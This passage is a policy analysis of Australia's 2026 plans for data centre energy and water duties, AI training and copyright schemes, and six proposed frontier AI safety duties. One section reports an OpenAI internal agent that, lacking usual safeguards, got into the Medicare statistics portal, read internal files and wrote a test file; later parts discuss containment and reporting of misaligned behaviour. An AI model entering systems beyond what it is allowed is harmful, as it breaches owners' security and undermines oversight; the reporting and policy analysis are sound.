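Albanese said in his July speech that large data centres would have to "build new renewable energy generation and firming", according to PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*. On 28 July most energy ministers agreed to require data centres to offset their demand with additional renewable generation. Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented, and Argus Media reports that they also opposed any national approach.

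Queensland and the Northern Territory both had financial reasons to object. The public owns the Territory's electricity system, and the Queensland government owns much of the heavy infrastructure in its state's system. The law firm Sparke Helmore noted that investors had recently shown significant interest in building data centres in the Territory. David Crisafulli, Queensland's premier, wanted the state to choose its own mix of gas, coal and renewables. The Territory's chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, rejected what she called federal attempts to override its decisions. "Territorians hate nothing more than being dictated to by Canberra," she said, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026).

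Bowen at first refused to give way. PV Tech reported that in August he told the states they could add stricter requirements but not weaken the national ones, and that he said the Commonwealth would use all its powers, including legislation. Mansour and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Commonwealth could have overridden the states on this.

Albanese made concessions when he met the state and territory leaders on 26 August. The meeting's statement left out the requirement to underwrite new renewable generation, as W.Media notes in *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open*. Albanese said the leaders had accommodated differences between states "in a flexible way". Bowen later explained that this meant gas plants could firm renewables in place of batteries, and state-owned fossil fuel generators could apply to be a data centre's main source of electricity,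 according to Lau (2026) in *Data Centre Renewable Rules Face Fresh State-Federal Clash*.

The concession on state-owned generators matters much more than the one on firming. Albanese had promised "firming" in July without excluding gas, and a grid that runs mostly on renewables can include a gas plant that runs on a few still evenings, but not a coal or gas station that supplies a data centre all year. Headlines that described a complete reversal exaggerated, because the federal government did not tell the other states to drop the renewables requirement.

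The Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young said Labor had "opened the door to more gas", while the pipeline association welcomed the decision and argued that using gas alongside renewables would ease pressure on prices. The effect on prices depends on how much gas there is to spare. In late November Gordon and Runciman (2026), in *The data centre black hole that could swallow Labor’s gas reservation policy*, warned that data centres' growing demand for energy could derail the federal plan to reserve gas for Australian customers. If they are right, households that heat or cook with gas could pay for data centres through their gas bills as well as their electricity bills.

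The September consultation paper did not end the dispute. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet put the paper's power duties under the heading "Make a positive contribution to Australia’s energy transition", which is much looser than a promise that data centres will be net generators. A company could contribute to the transition by installing a battery and still take far more energy from the grid than it put in. Hannam (2026) reported in *Massive loophole* that the paper had cast doubt on the government's determination to power new data centres with renewables and to limit their emissions. The criticism is fair if the bill is as loose as the heading, but not if the bill sets a precise duty.

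The exemption could also spread to other states. On 13 November, Hannam (2026) reported in *Energy minister for Australia's most renewable state says he's "absolutely fine"* that another state's energy minister had no objection to gas-firmed data centres and might depart from the federal plan. Hannam still described that plan as requiring new renewable energy. A state that accepts gas only as backup is asking for far less than Queensland did, but each concession makes it harder for the federal government to refuse the next state.

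### Water, sites and neighbours

Data centres use water mainly for cooling. If the example centre used one litre per kilowatt-hour, it would need about 700 million litres a year, as much as 3,500 homes using 200,000 litres each. It could use much less water by cooling with fans and refrigeration, but this usually takes more electricity. A strict limit on water can therefore make the energy duties harder to meet, and the right balance will differ between Hobart and a dry inland town.

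The duty to pay for extra water infrastructure, such as a pipe or a recycling plant, is fairly easy to enforce, because a water utility can charge data centres for it. Mansour and colleagues report that New South Wales has asked its pricing tribunal to review what data centres pay for water, so that charges better reflect the full cost of supplying them. The duty to minimise water use is harder to enforce unless the bill or its regulations set a measurable limit, such as a maximum number of litres per kilowatt-hour. Even an efficient centre that has paid for its infrastructure would compete with households for water in a drought, so the rules would also have to settle who cuts back first.

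The Climate Council recommends making best-practice energy and water ratings the standard for all data centres, and publishing more about their current and future water use. Published figures would help a local council compare what a developer promised with what the centre uses five years later.

Mansour and colleagues describe the rules on land as the newest and least developed part of the plan. One aim is to stop very large data centres from crowding out housing. The AEMC recommends that every state draw up an infrastructure plan showing where there is enough network capacity and water. This could do more to keep household bills down than an upgrade fee, because a data centre built where the network has spare capacity may not need an upgrade. However, the states would have to draw up the plans, and it is not yet clear whether developers would have to follow them.

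The community duty is to "engage meaningfully" with residents and councils. Unless the rules specify what a company must disclose and when, it could hold meetings, record the objections and build anyway. The NextDC protests suggest that the required disclosures should cover power lines. A network company was building those lines, so a duty limited to the data centre's own site would have missed much of what residents objected to.

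### Projects that get in before the rules

The duties would cover only new centres, but what counts as new is open to argument. A developer might have land but no planning approval, or planning approval but no grid connection, or might add 50 megawatts to a centre that opened in 2020. Mallesons explains that in past changes to the electricity rules, projects kept the old terms if they had reached a certain stage in the connection process. Bowen did not mention any such protection in his requests on network costs, and the law firm expects the government to prefer applying the new charges broadly, including to data centres that have already applied to connect.

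A company could also avoid a 30-megawatt threshold by building two 29-megawatt centres next to each other. The AEMC has asked how the rules should treat several centres with the same owner, and the sensible answer is to add together the capacity of those that share a site or a grid connection.

The day after the August retreat, the Greens called for an urgent moratorium on big AI data centres while the government developed the standards. In the Australian Greens' *PM’s data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026), Hanson-Young accused Albanese of giving in to the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies. A moratorium would stop projects already awaiting approval from avoiding the duties by getting approved before the law starts.

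It would also stop projects that planned to bring their own supply, and it would be hard to impose. The states issue most of the approvals, and Queensland and the Northern Territory had just fought for the freedom to attract data centres on their own terms. A cut-off date would achieve much of the same result with less disruption. The government could announce now that the duties will apply to any large centre without a signed connection agreement by a certain date, and then write that date into the bill. Developers could keep building, but they would gain nothing by rushing. The AEMC's warning about retroactive changes would still apply to companies that had already committed money, which is a good reason to announce the date early.

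### The clause that defines which supply counts

The rule on which electricity counts towards a data centre's duty would do most to determine whether households are protected. Bills and blackouts depend more on whether the supply is new and available on a windless evening than on its fuel, which has been the focus of public debate and largely determines the effect on emissions. A new gas plant would help prevent blackouts, though it would add to emissions and to demand for gas. Emissions would fall with a new solar farm, but without a battery it would supply no power to the grid at 9 pm.

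The August concession is risky for households because it could let a large centre count power from generators that Queensland already owns, such as a coal station that has been running for decades. The operator of the example centre could then comply in full while leaving everyone else on the grid with 80 megawatts less to share. The centre would add roughly as much power as it uses if the clause instead requires every large centre to pay for additional supply, matched by time of day and backed by firm capacity.

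## Can creators control AI training while Australia invites it?

To train their models, AI companies need power, water and enormous amounts of text, music and pictures, much of which other people own. The government wants them to do this training in Australia, but in July Albanese also promised creators control over the use and price of their work, and called anything less "theft".

Developers say they can't get permission from everyone whose work they want to use. If they are right, the government will have to accept either less training or less control for creators. Albanese saw no conflict between the two. He said that no country yet gave artists enough control over training, and that Australia could best protect its own artists by being "active and involved". He has a point, because Australian copyright law has little effect on training done overseas.

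### Copying under the current law

The Copyright Act 1968 gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce all or a substantial part of it, and saving a file on a computer counts as reproduction. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or style. To train a language model, a developer usually downloads the text, cleans it, saves it in a dataset and runs it through the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece of text more accurately. The early steps make complete copies, so a developer who carries them out in Australia needs permission or an exception. It is harder to say whether the finished model also contains a copy, because it stores numbers instead of text but can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

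Australia's fair dealing exception to copyright is narrower than American fair use. It covers only listed purposes, such as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. Research is the closest to AI training, but the copying must also be fair, which depends on factors such as how much the developer copies and how this affects the market for the work. Under the Act, copying one chapter or 10% of a published book for research or study is automatically fair, but a developer copies the whole book. A separate exception for temporary copies is little help to a company that keeps its dataset for months. Dundas Lawyers advises businesses to treat text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works, as prohibited unless they have a licence.

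A court may soon test that advice. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that on 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action, reportedly Australia's first over AI and copyright. The firm is considering claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic.

Any such case will raise the question of where the copying took place. If a company downloads a Tasmanian novel to a server in Virginia and trains its model there, American law governs the copying. Owens (2026) reports in *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* that an American court found Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books did not breach copyright but its use of pirated copies did. Anthropic settled for US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 for each of 500,000 books. The Australian Treasury, which counted 81 such lawsuits in the United States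 by February 2026, considered the law there unsettled.

Australian law could still apply to a chatbot that gives Australian users long extracts from the novel, but it can't stop the training or make the company pay for it. A strict law therefore prevents unlicensed training only in Australia. This is the best argument for a compromise, but it holds only if the compromise gives creators something they don't have now.

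### The exception the government rejected

A text and data mining exception would let companies copy works for analysis, including AI training, without asking or paying. Mallesons' *Creators first* traces the idea to a 2016 report in which the Productivity Commission said that reform would help medical and scientific researchers. In *Australian copyright law is inhibiting the development of AI*, the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte (2020) looked at how the government might remove that obstacle.

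The Productivity Commission raised the exception again in August 2025, this time as a new kind of fair dealing, according to Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025). The Australian Society of Authors (2025) opposed it and supported direct and collective licensing instead. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. In a release published by the Attorney-General's Department, she objected that it would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". The Commission later recommended waiting three years before creating any exception for AI, according to a letter to Albanese from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of film, music, publishing and other creative groups.

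Mallesons wondered how firm the rejection was and thought consultation might still lead to a narrower exception. In August, the lawyer Jessica Bell (2026) expected the new law to ban training on Australian works without authorisation. Within weeks, a leak showed that the government was considering something quite different.

### What the developers want

Anthropic's position is known mainly from a Treasury briefing note that the *Australian Financial Review* obtained. Owens reports that the company's planned investment in model development and data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic wanted to know what it would owe, particularly to a "long tail" of small rights holders who are hard to identify and license from individually. It did not ask for a complete exemption.

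*AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that by July, AI companies were proposing to pay yearly into a fund for creators in return for a text and data mining exemption. *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (AdNews, 2026) describes Anthropic's offer a little differently, as a pool of money to pay for content if there was a simple way to make overall deals with owners. The first is an exception with a fee attached, while the second could be an ordinary licence, which an author can refuse.

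OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, was blunter, reportedly saying in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remain. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had just signed its first Australian data centre lease, in Queensland. The article predicted that Anthropic would use the site to run its Claude models, not train them, unless the law changed. So Australia may lose the training over copyright but still get some of the data centres, and the government would lose less by refusing a deal than the headline investment figures imply.

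Not all of the technology industry wanted a special scheme. The AIIA (2025), an association of technology companies, told the Attorney-General's Department that relying on voluntary licences would encourage investment in standard contracts, licensing marketplaces and better records of who owns what.

### What authors, musicians and publishers want

Creators' groups mostly accept AI training if companies ask first and pay. The music rights body APRA AMCOS (2026) applauded Albanese's July speech for its "clear and unequivocal support". Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, told developers that if they said what they needed, "we'll negotiate a price". Its November statement, *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), responded to a parliamentary report on AI.

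The Copyright Agency collects copying fees for authors, publishers and visual artists. Its *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025) asked the government to favour AI built on legally sourced content when it buys software, funds AI projects or designs tax incentives. The agency's chief executive, Josephine Johnston, rejected the creators' fund because it would leave people's rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities". A later government could indeed cut the fund in any budget. But the agency has an interest in the outcome because it would probably administer licences for books.

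News publishers have objected most to losing the right to refuse. In an October letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, and other groups said the proposals would let companies take content without permission by "flipping the default". News Corp's Australian chairman, Michael Miller, wants developers to negotiate directly with owners. Direct negotiation suits News Corp, which already has an agreement with OpenAI, better than it suits a country newspaper. It may not suit journalists either, because their employers usually own the copyright in what they write. The journalists' union had already asked for a guaranteed share of such deals. According to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026), the union also criticised the government for meeting OpenAI and Anthropic executives days after the leak.

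### The possible schemes

Rowland's department has been consulting an advisory group that includes artists' organisations, publishers, libraries, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Copyright and AI*, by the MinterEllison lawyers Milicevic and Giles (2025), lists three models from that consultation: a statutory licence, a licence run by collecting societies, and voluntary licences. Later proposals added more. The government has not settled how anyone would prove that a company used a work, so the last column of the table gives the usual or most likely method of proof.

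| Scheme | Who sets the price | Can a creator refuse? | How use would be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The owner and the company | Yes | Records required by the contract; without a contract, evidence obtained through a court |
| Voluntary collective licence | A collecting society and the company | Yes, by staying out | Company reports or sampling |
| Extended collective licence, which also covers non-members | A collecting society and the company | Only by opting out | Company reports or sampling; the society must also trace non-members |
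| Statutory licence | The law, or the Copyright Tribunal if the parties disagree | No | Company reports or sampling |
| Permission to use everything else after enough deals | Nobody, for works outside the deals | Only by opting out | The company shows that it has signed enough deals, not which other works it used |
| Payment into a central fund | The government | Only by opting out | The company shows that it has paid |

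Australia already has statutory licences, which let schools, for example, copy parts of books without asking and pay through a collecting society. Thomson Geer points out that under a similar licence for AI training, creators would lose the right to refuse. Pinsent Masons thinks set payments would make costs predictable for AI companies but would contradict the government's commitment to creators' control. Unlike schools, AI models can also compete with the authors whose work is copied, because a model trained on novels can produce more novels.

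Screenrights (2025), a society that had A$43.5 million to distribute to film and television rights holders in 2024–25, supports extended collective licensing. If the society can locate people whom AI companies can't, this would be the easiest way to pay them.

The research organisation Good Ancestors has suggested a further variation in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*. A company would buy a training permit from the government, which would protect it from copyright claims. Australian rights holders could opt out, and a separate fund would support creators. The permit fee would go into general revenue, so the amount creators received would not necessarily depend on what companies paid.

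### Which schemes the government favours

In October 2025 Rowland said the consultation would examine whether to create a "paid collective licensing framework" for AI. This showed an interest in collective licences but did not commit her to anything. The September 2026 paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes, under "Conditions for AI training", a part headed with a reference to supporting writers, musicians, artists and journalists "to thrive". Any of the schemes could fit under that heading. A company could support musicians by paying into a fund without asking their permission, so "support" is a much weaker promise than the control Albanese offered in July.

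The leaked government proposal "AI on Australian Terms" is better evidence. Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of the confidential document on 15 September. Under one model, a company that had signed deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not "digitally protected". Under the other, deals with collecting societies and similar bodies would also cover non-members in the same industry, unless those non-members had protected their work. By November, Dino (2026), in *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*, was describing the choice as a central fund or a minimum number of deals. The proposals may have changed, or the reports may describe different parts of them.

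The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". In July, IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026) had said much the same about the AI companies' own proposal. The description fits the model based on a minimum number of deals, because a company could use a work without ever paying its owner. It fits the collective model less well, because that model is supposed to pay non-members. Labor said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

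Bansal reports that on 24 November Parliament's joint select committee on AI recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. The committee also wanted more transparency about training data. It did not explain how payment would work. As Bansal points out, under a payment scheme a company could go ahead with training once it paid, while creators in a class action would argue that the company needed their consent first.

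### One novel under each scheme

Suppose a novelist in Hobart published a book with a small press in 2019. She owns the book's AI rights and belongs to no collecting society. A company wants to train a model in Queensland on 500,000 books, including hers. The sums in this example are illustrative.

Under individual licences, a novelist can refuse to let an AI company train on her book or ask for A$3,000, but the company will probably never contact her. If it cost A$500 to find and negotiate with each of 500,000 owners, the company would spend A$250 million before paying for any books. It would instead sign with a few big publishers and leave her novel out, so she would have complete control over its use in training but no income from licensing it.

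Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, doesn't accept that there are too many owners to deal with. He said AI companies seem unwilling to engage with "far fewer suppliers" than the supermarkets do, let alone Spotify or Netflix. But Spotify gets most of its music through record labels and distributors, so his comparison supports collective deals better than it supports half a million separate ones.

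She could join the Copyright Agency, which began asking its members in March about licences that would cover model training (Copyright Agency, 2026). If the agency negotiated A$50 million a year for the 500,000 books and divided it equally, she would receive A$100 a year before fees. She could withhold her book, but she couldn't insist on A$3,000 and stay in the scheme.

An extended collective licence would cover her book without her joining anything. She would be owed the same A$100 if the society could find her, and she could opt out if she heard about the scheme in time. Under a statutory licence, she would get whatever the law or the tribunal set, and she couldn't refuse.

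She would do worst under the minimum-deals model. Once the company had enough agreements, it could use her novel without paying her unless she had digitally protected it, and it would have little reason to sign more deals than the law required. Protecting a novel is also difficult. One common method is robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website not to collect. She can put one on her own site, but not on a pirate site that hosts a copy of her book. The News/Media Alliance calls such instructions "unworkable". Opting out after a model has been trained wouldn't help much either, since there is no reliable way to remove one book's influence from it.

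Pocock alleged that ministers were considering a copyright exemption for AI companies in return for at least A$50 billion of investment in data centres and about A$350 million a year for a central fund. The government called his account inaccurate. Such a fund might pay individual creators something, or its managers might spend the money on film and opera.

If the company copied her book without the right to, she would have to prove it. The abandoned 2024 guardrails would have helped by requiring developers to obtain data legally and disclose their sources, as the Copyright Agency (2024) noted when it welcomed them. Now she would need a court order to see the dataset, and her claim would not cover the legal fees. The Attorney-General's Department is considering a small claims forum, but its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* describes the forum as a way to deal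 with infringement in AI outputs. A forum limited to outputs couldn't hear her complaint about training, though the Treasury note mentions a broader enforcement regime that might cover it.

Some creators would gain nothing from any of these schemes. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, warns that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright. A community whose traditional stories appear in a training dataset may therefore be unable to grant or refuse a licence for them.

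### Legal limits on a compromise

The Digital Creators Coalition argues that the government's proposals would breach several treaties, including the free trade agreement with the United States. It objects most specifically to a fund that pays only Australians, because the agreement requires Australia to treat American rights holders no worse than its own. If the coalition is right, the fund would have to pay American authors and musicians too, and Australians would get a much smaller share.

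The Constitution lets the Commonwealth acquire property only "on just terms", and Sims thinks overseas owners could argue that the proposals fail this test. Compulsory payments would also need careful drafting. In 1993 the High Court struck down a levy on blank tapes, meant to compensate copyright owners for home recording, because it was a tax in an Act that also dealt with other matters. Parliament could avoid that mistake by passing a separate taxing Act. The argument about just terms is harder to avoid if a company can use a work without paying its owner.

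### When the owner doesn't reply

The bill's most important copyright clause will set out what a company may do when a work's owner hasn't answered. Most owners won't answer, because they won't have heard of the scheme or won't have time to deal with it.

Albanese can keep his promise of control if a creator's silence counts as refusal. Companies could still train in Australia on licensed works and on works whose copyright has expired, but those that want to train on everything would probably keep doing so abroad. Treating silence as consent might bring more training to Australia, but only creators who knew how to object would have any control.

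A collective licence could soften the second choice if the bill required companies to pay non-members, check a free register of objections before each training run and publish a list of the books they used. The Hobart novelist would then have a reasonable chance of receiving her A$100, but she still wouldn't control the price and would have to register any objection before training began.

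## What the planned safety duties would require of frontier AI companies

Safety, like payment for creators, first appeared in the plan as a condition on companies that train models in Australia. The September consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet put safety and incident reporting first among these conditions, under the heading "Australia’s security and safety will benefit from AI training". This makes some sense, because officials can more easily inspect a company that has staff and computers in the country. But a company could avoid the conditions by training its models abroad, as nearly all frontier developers already do.

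On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced much broader duties that would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A company that sells a chatbot to Australians from a data centre in Texas would have to comply, even if it never trained a model in Queensland. The duties are not yet law. The change since September followed the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website.

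### The Medicare portal breach

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which administers it, publishes figures on its use through an online portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, and this one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another federal body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then got into the Medicare portal.

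Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The government tabled these documents in Parliament in November.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing "billions" of past evaluation and training runs |
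| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
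| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. His government did not yet know about the breach when he announced the standards on 15 July, almost four weeks later.

The agent does not seem to have reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and Albanese also said no personal details were obtained. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since been made public, according to *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026). The agent did read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. The summary of *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*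 (So, 2026) mentions the "hacking of a Medicare database", which sounds worse than the evidence shows.

Accounts first differed on whether the agent had also changed anything. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI said in an email of 10 September, which ABC News later obtained, that the agent had created "a small test file" on the server and read it back. Albanese was therefore right that the agent had written something, though one test file is a minor change.

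Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response when he disclosed the breach. In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so at the time. He also conceded that its direct effects were minor. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

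OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the incident to write to Australia, and it used a general inbox for a matter that plainly needed a phone call. The government also handled the warning poorly, taking another nine days to get it to the Prime Minister's office. The tabled messages show that by then government staff were worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

### From the breach to the announcement

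On 12 October the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early as a condition of training them in Australia. The committee is bipartisan, and its co-chair, Jonno Duniam, is a Liberal senator. Coalition members therefore backed a more intrusive proposal than anything the government has since announced, so the opposition may find it hard to argue that the safety duties go too far.

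Albanese had commissioned a "rapid review" of how the government deals with AI-driven cyber incidents. His department ran it with five other bodies, including the Office of AI and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the agency that had overlooked the email for a day and a half was helping to review the response. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it kept the findings secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but nobody outside government can check this.

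The recommendations and the six duties are separate, although they came out on the same day. The review says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The duties are a firmer promise because Albanese said companies would have to meet them, but they too need an Act of Parliament.

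### Who would have to comply

The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. That clearly includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is much less clear whether it includes a company with the tenth-best model, or an Australian firm that trains another company's model further on mining data. Because "most advanced" is relative, a company could also fall outside the definition when a competitor releases a better model, even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

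Other governments decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used to train them. This is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold gets out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. A sensible bill would set a threshold and let the regulator add models that fall below it, roughly as the European Union does.

### The six duties

The first duty is to maintain **security controls** through development and deployment. A company would presumably have to protect its models from theft, restrict who can change them and keep logs of what they do. The government has not named a technical standard or made clear whether "security" means only keeping intruders out or also containing the company's own models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes additional "cybersecurity safeguards", which could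 mean either. The bill should deal with containment explicitly, because a company with good defences against hackers can still let an agent under test get onto the internet.

Companies would also be responsible for **managing serious risks** from their models. In practice, a developer would test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and would add safeguards or withhold the model if it could. White reports a requirement to assess risks, which is weaker because a company can assess a risk and then do nothing about it. The government has not said which risks it means or how much risk is too much. If the bill lets companies decide both, a developer could comply by judging its own risks acceptable.

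The third duty is to allow **independent evaluation**. Officials said that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The value of this depends on details that the government has yet to settle:

- whether the institute tests a model before its release or only afterwards;
- whether it sees the model without its safeguards, which is the best way to find out what the model can do;
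- whether it can test models that the company uses only internally;
- what happens if a model does badly.

The institute would gain a lot from early access to unreleased models, and almost nothing from a right to test chatbots that anyone can already use. But it would need people who know how to use that early access. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair, given that the institute's funding averages about A$7.5 million a year.

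Companies would have to **report incidents** to the government "rapidly", but the government has not set a deadline or defined an incident. The review suggested that reports should cover cyber incidents involving agents and "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Misaligned behaviour is common and mostly trivial. A company that carries out a billion training and evaluation runs would have to report 1,000 incidents even if only one run in a million counted. The definition therefore has to exclude trivial cases but still cover a breach like the one in June, which did little damage.

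The time limit also needs a starting point. Australia's critical infrastructure law offers a precedent. It requires operators of important assets to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and others within 72 hours. That law puts the duty on the victim of an attack, whereas the new one would put it on the company whose AI model carried out the attack, since that company may be the only party that knows about it.

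**Publishing a safety and security framework** is probably the easiest of the six duties to meet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish documents that explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they would do if they found them. The bill could set minimum contents for these frameworks and make it an offence for a company to break its published promises. Without the offence, a company would have a reason to promise as little as possible.

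Finally, companies would have to **comply with updated standards** as the technology changes. Officials could revise the technical rules without a new Act, which answers Charlton and Ayres's complaint that an AI Act would soon be out of date. But companies can't know exactly what they are agreeing to. The government has not said who would write the updates, how much notice companies would get or whether Parliament could reject a change. Parliament can disallow most regulations, and the same check would be reasonable here.

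### The regulator and its penalties

A new regulator would enforce the duties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to comply. The government calls it a "targeted" regulator, so it would presumably oversee frontier developers and leave banks, hospitals and employers to their existing regulators.

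The regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which would test models but still have no power to punish anyone. Separating testing from enforcement may encourage companies to speak more openly to technical staff, since those staff can't fine them. Countries often separate air accident investigators from aviation regulators partly for this reason. The arrangement fails if the institute can't pass on what it finds, or if the regulator has no experts of its own to judge it. The institute's evaluations would be independent of the companies but not of the government, because it belongs to the industry department, whose minister is trying to attract investment from the same companies, including OpenAI.

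The government has given no figure for the penalties. Because frontier developers are so large, it matters a great deal whether fines are a fixed sum or a share of revenue. For a company with annual revenue of US$30 billion, a US$1 million fine would equal about 18 minutes of revenue, whereas a fine of 3% of revenue would be US$900 million. The digital duty of care, which has a maximum penalty of 5% of global revenue, is a recent Australian precedent for a revenue-based fine.

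The announcement mentioned no power to halt training or withdraw a model, though a regulator may need to stop the use of a dangerous model when fines are not enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published eight days later by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Power to stop" among ten gaps in the regulation of frontier AI. Australia's six duties would address several of the other gaps, such as independent verification and incident reporting, but they don't cover protection for whistleblowers or stronger safeguards for releases that a company can't reverse.

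Criminal law might go further. Information Age reports that several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Prosecution would be difficult because the federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The agent is not a person, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs and cyber security minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

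The review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, which makes a company liable for bribes by its associates unless it shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent them. The suggested AI offence seems easier on companies, because its wording would require prosecutors to prove that the company's steps were inadequate. Prosecutors would also have to prove harm, and a court might find that some aggregate statistics and a test file involved little. The review separately suggested criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the regulatory duties, which could apply before anyone was harmed.

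### How Europe and California do it

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, already put safety duties on frontier developers. Both set out in detail much of what Australia has yet to decide.

| | Australia, as announced | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most advanced models; no threshold yet | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above US$500 million in annual revenue |
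| Serious risks | The company must manage them | The company must assess and reduce them | Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks |
| Outside evaluation | The company must allow it | The European Commission can evaluate a model and demand access | Not required; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | "Rapidly" | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
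| Maximum fine | "Significant" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation |

Australia's planned duties are closer to the European law than to the Californian one, mainly because they include outside evaluations. Their treatment of published frameworks resembles that of the Californian law, which also penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that complies with both laws would already be doing much of what Australia would require, which weakens any argument that the duties would drive frontier companies away.

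Australia needs a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's or Europe's, because the government says it wants to hear about incidents like the June breach, which might not have counted under either law. California's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European Act defines a serious incident mainly by serious harm to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, or by a breach of fundamental rights. It excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market. A voluntary European code goes further and asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five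 days.

### Enforcing the duties overseas

The Australian Parliament can pass laws about conduct in other countries, but enforcing them against a foreign company is harder. How hard depends on what the company wants from Australia.

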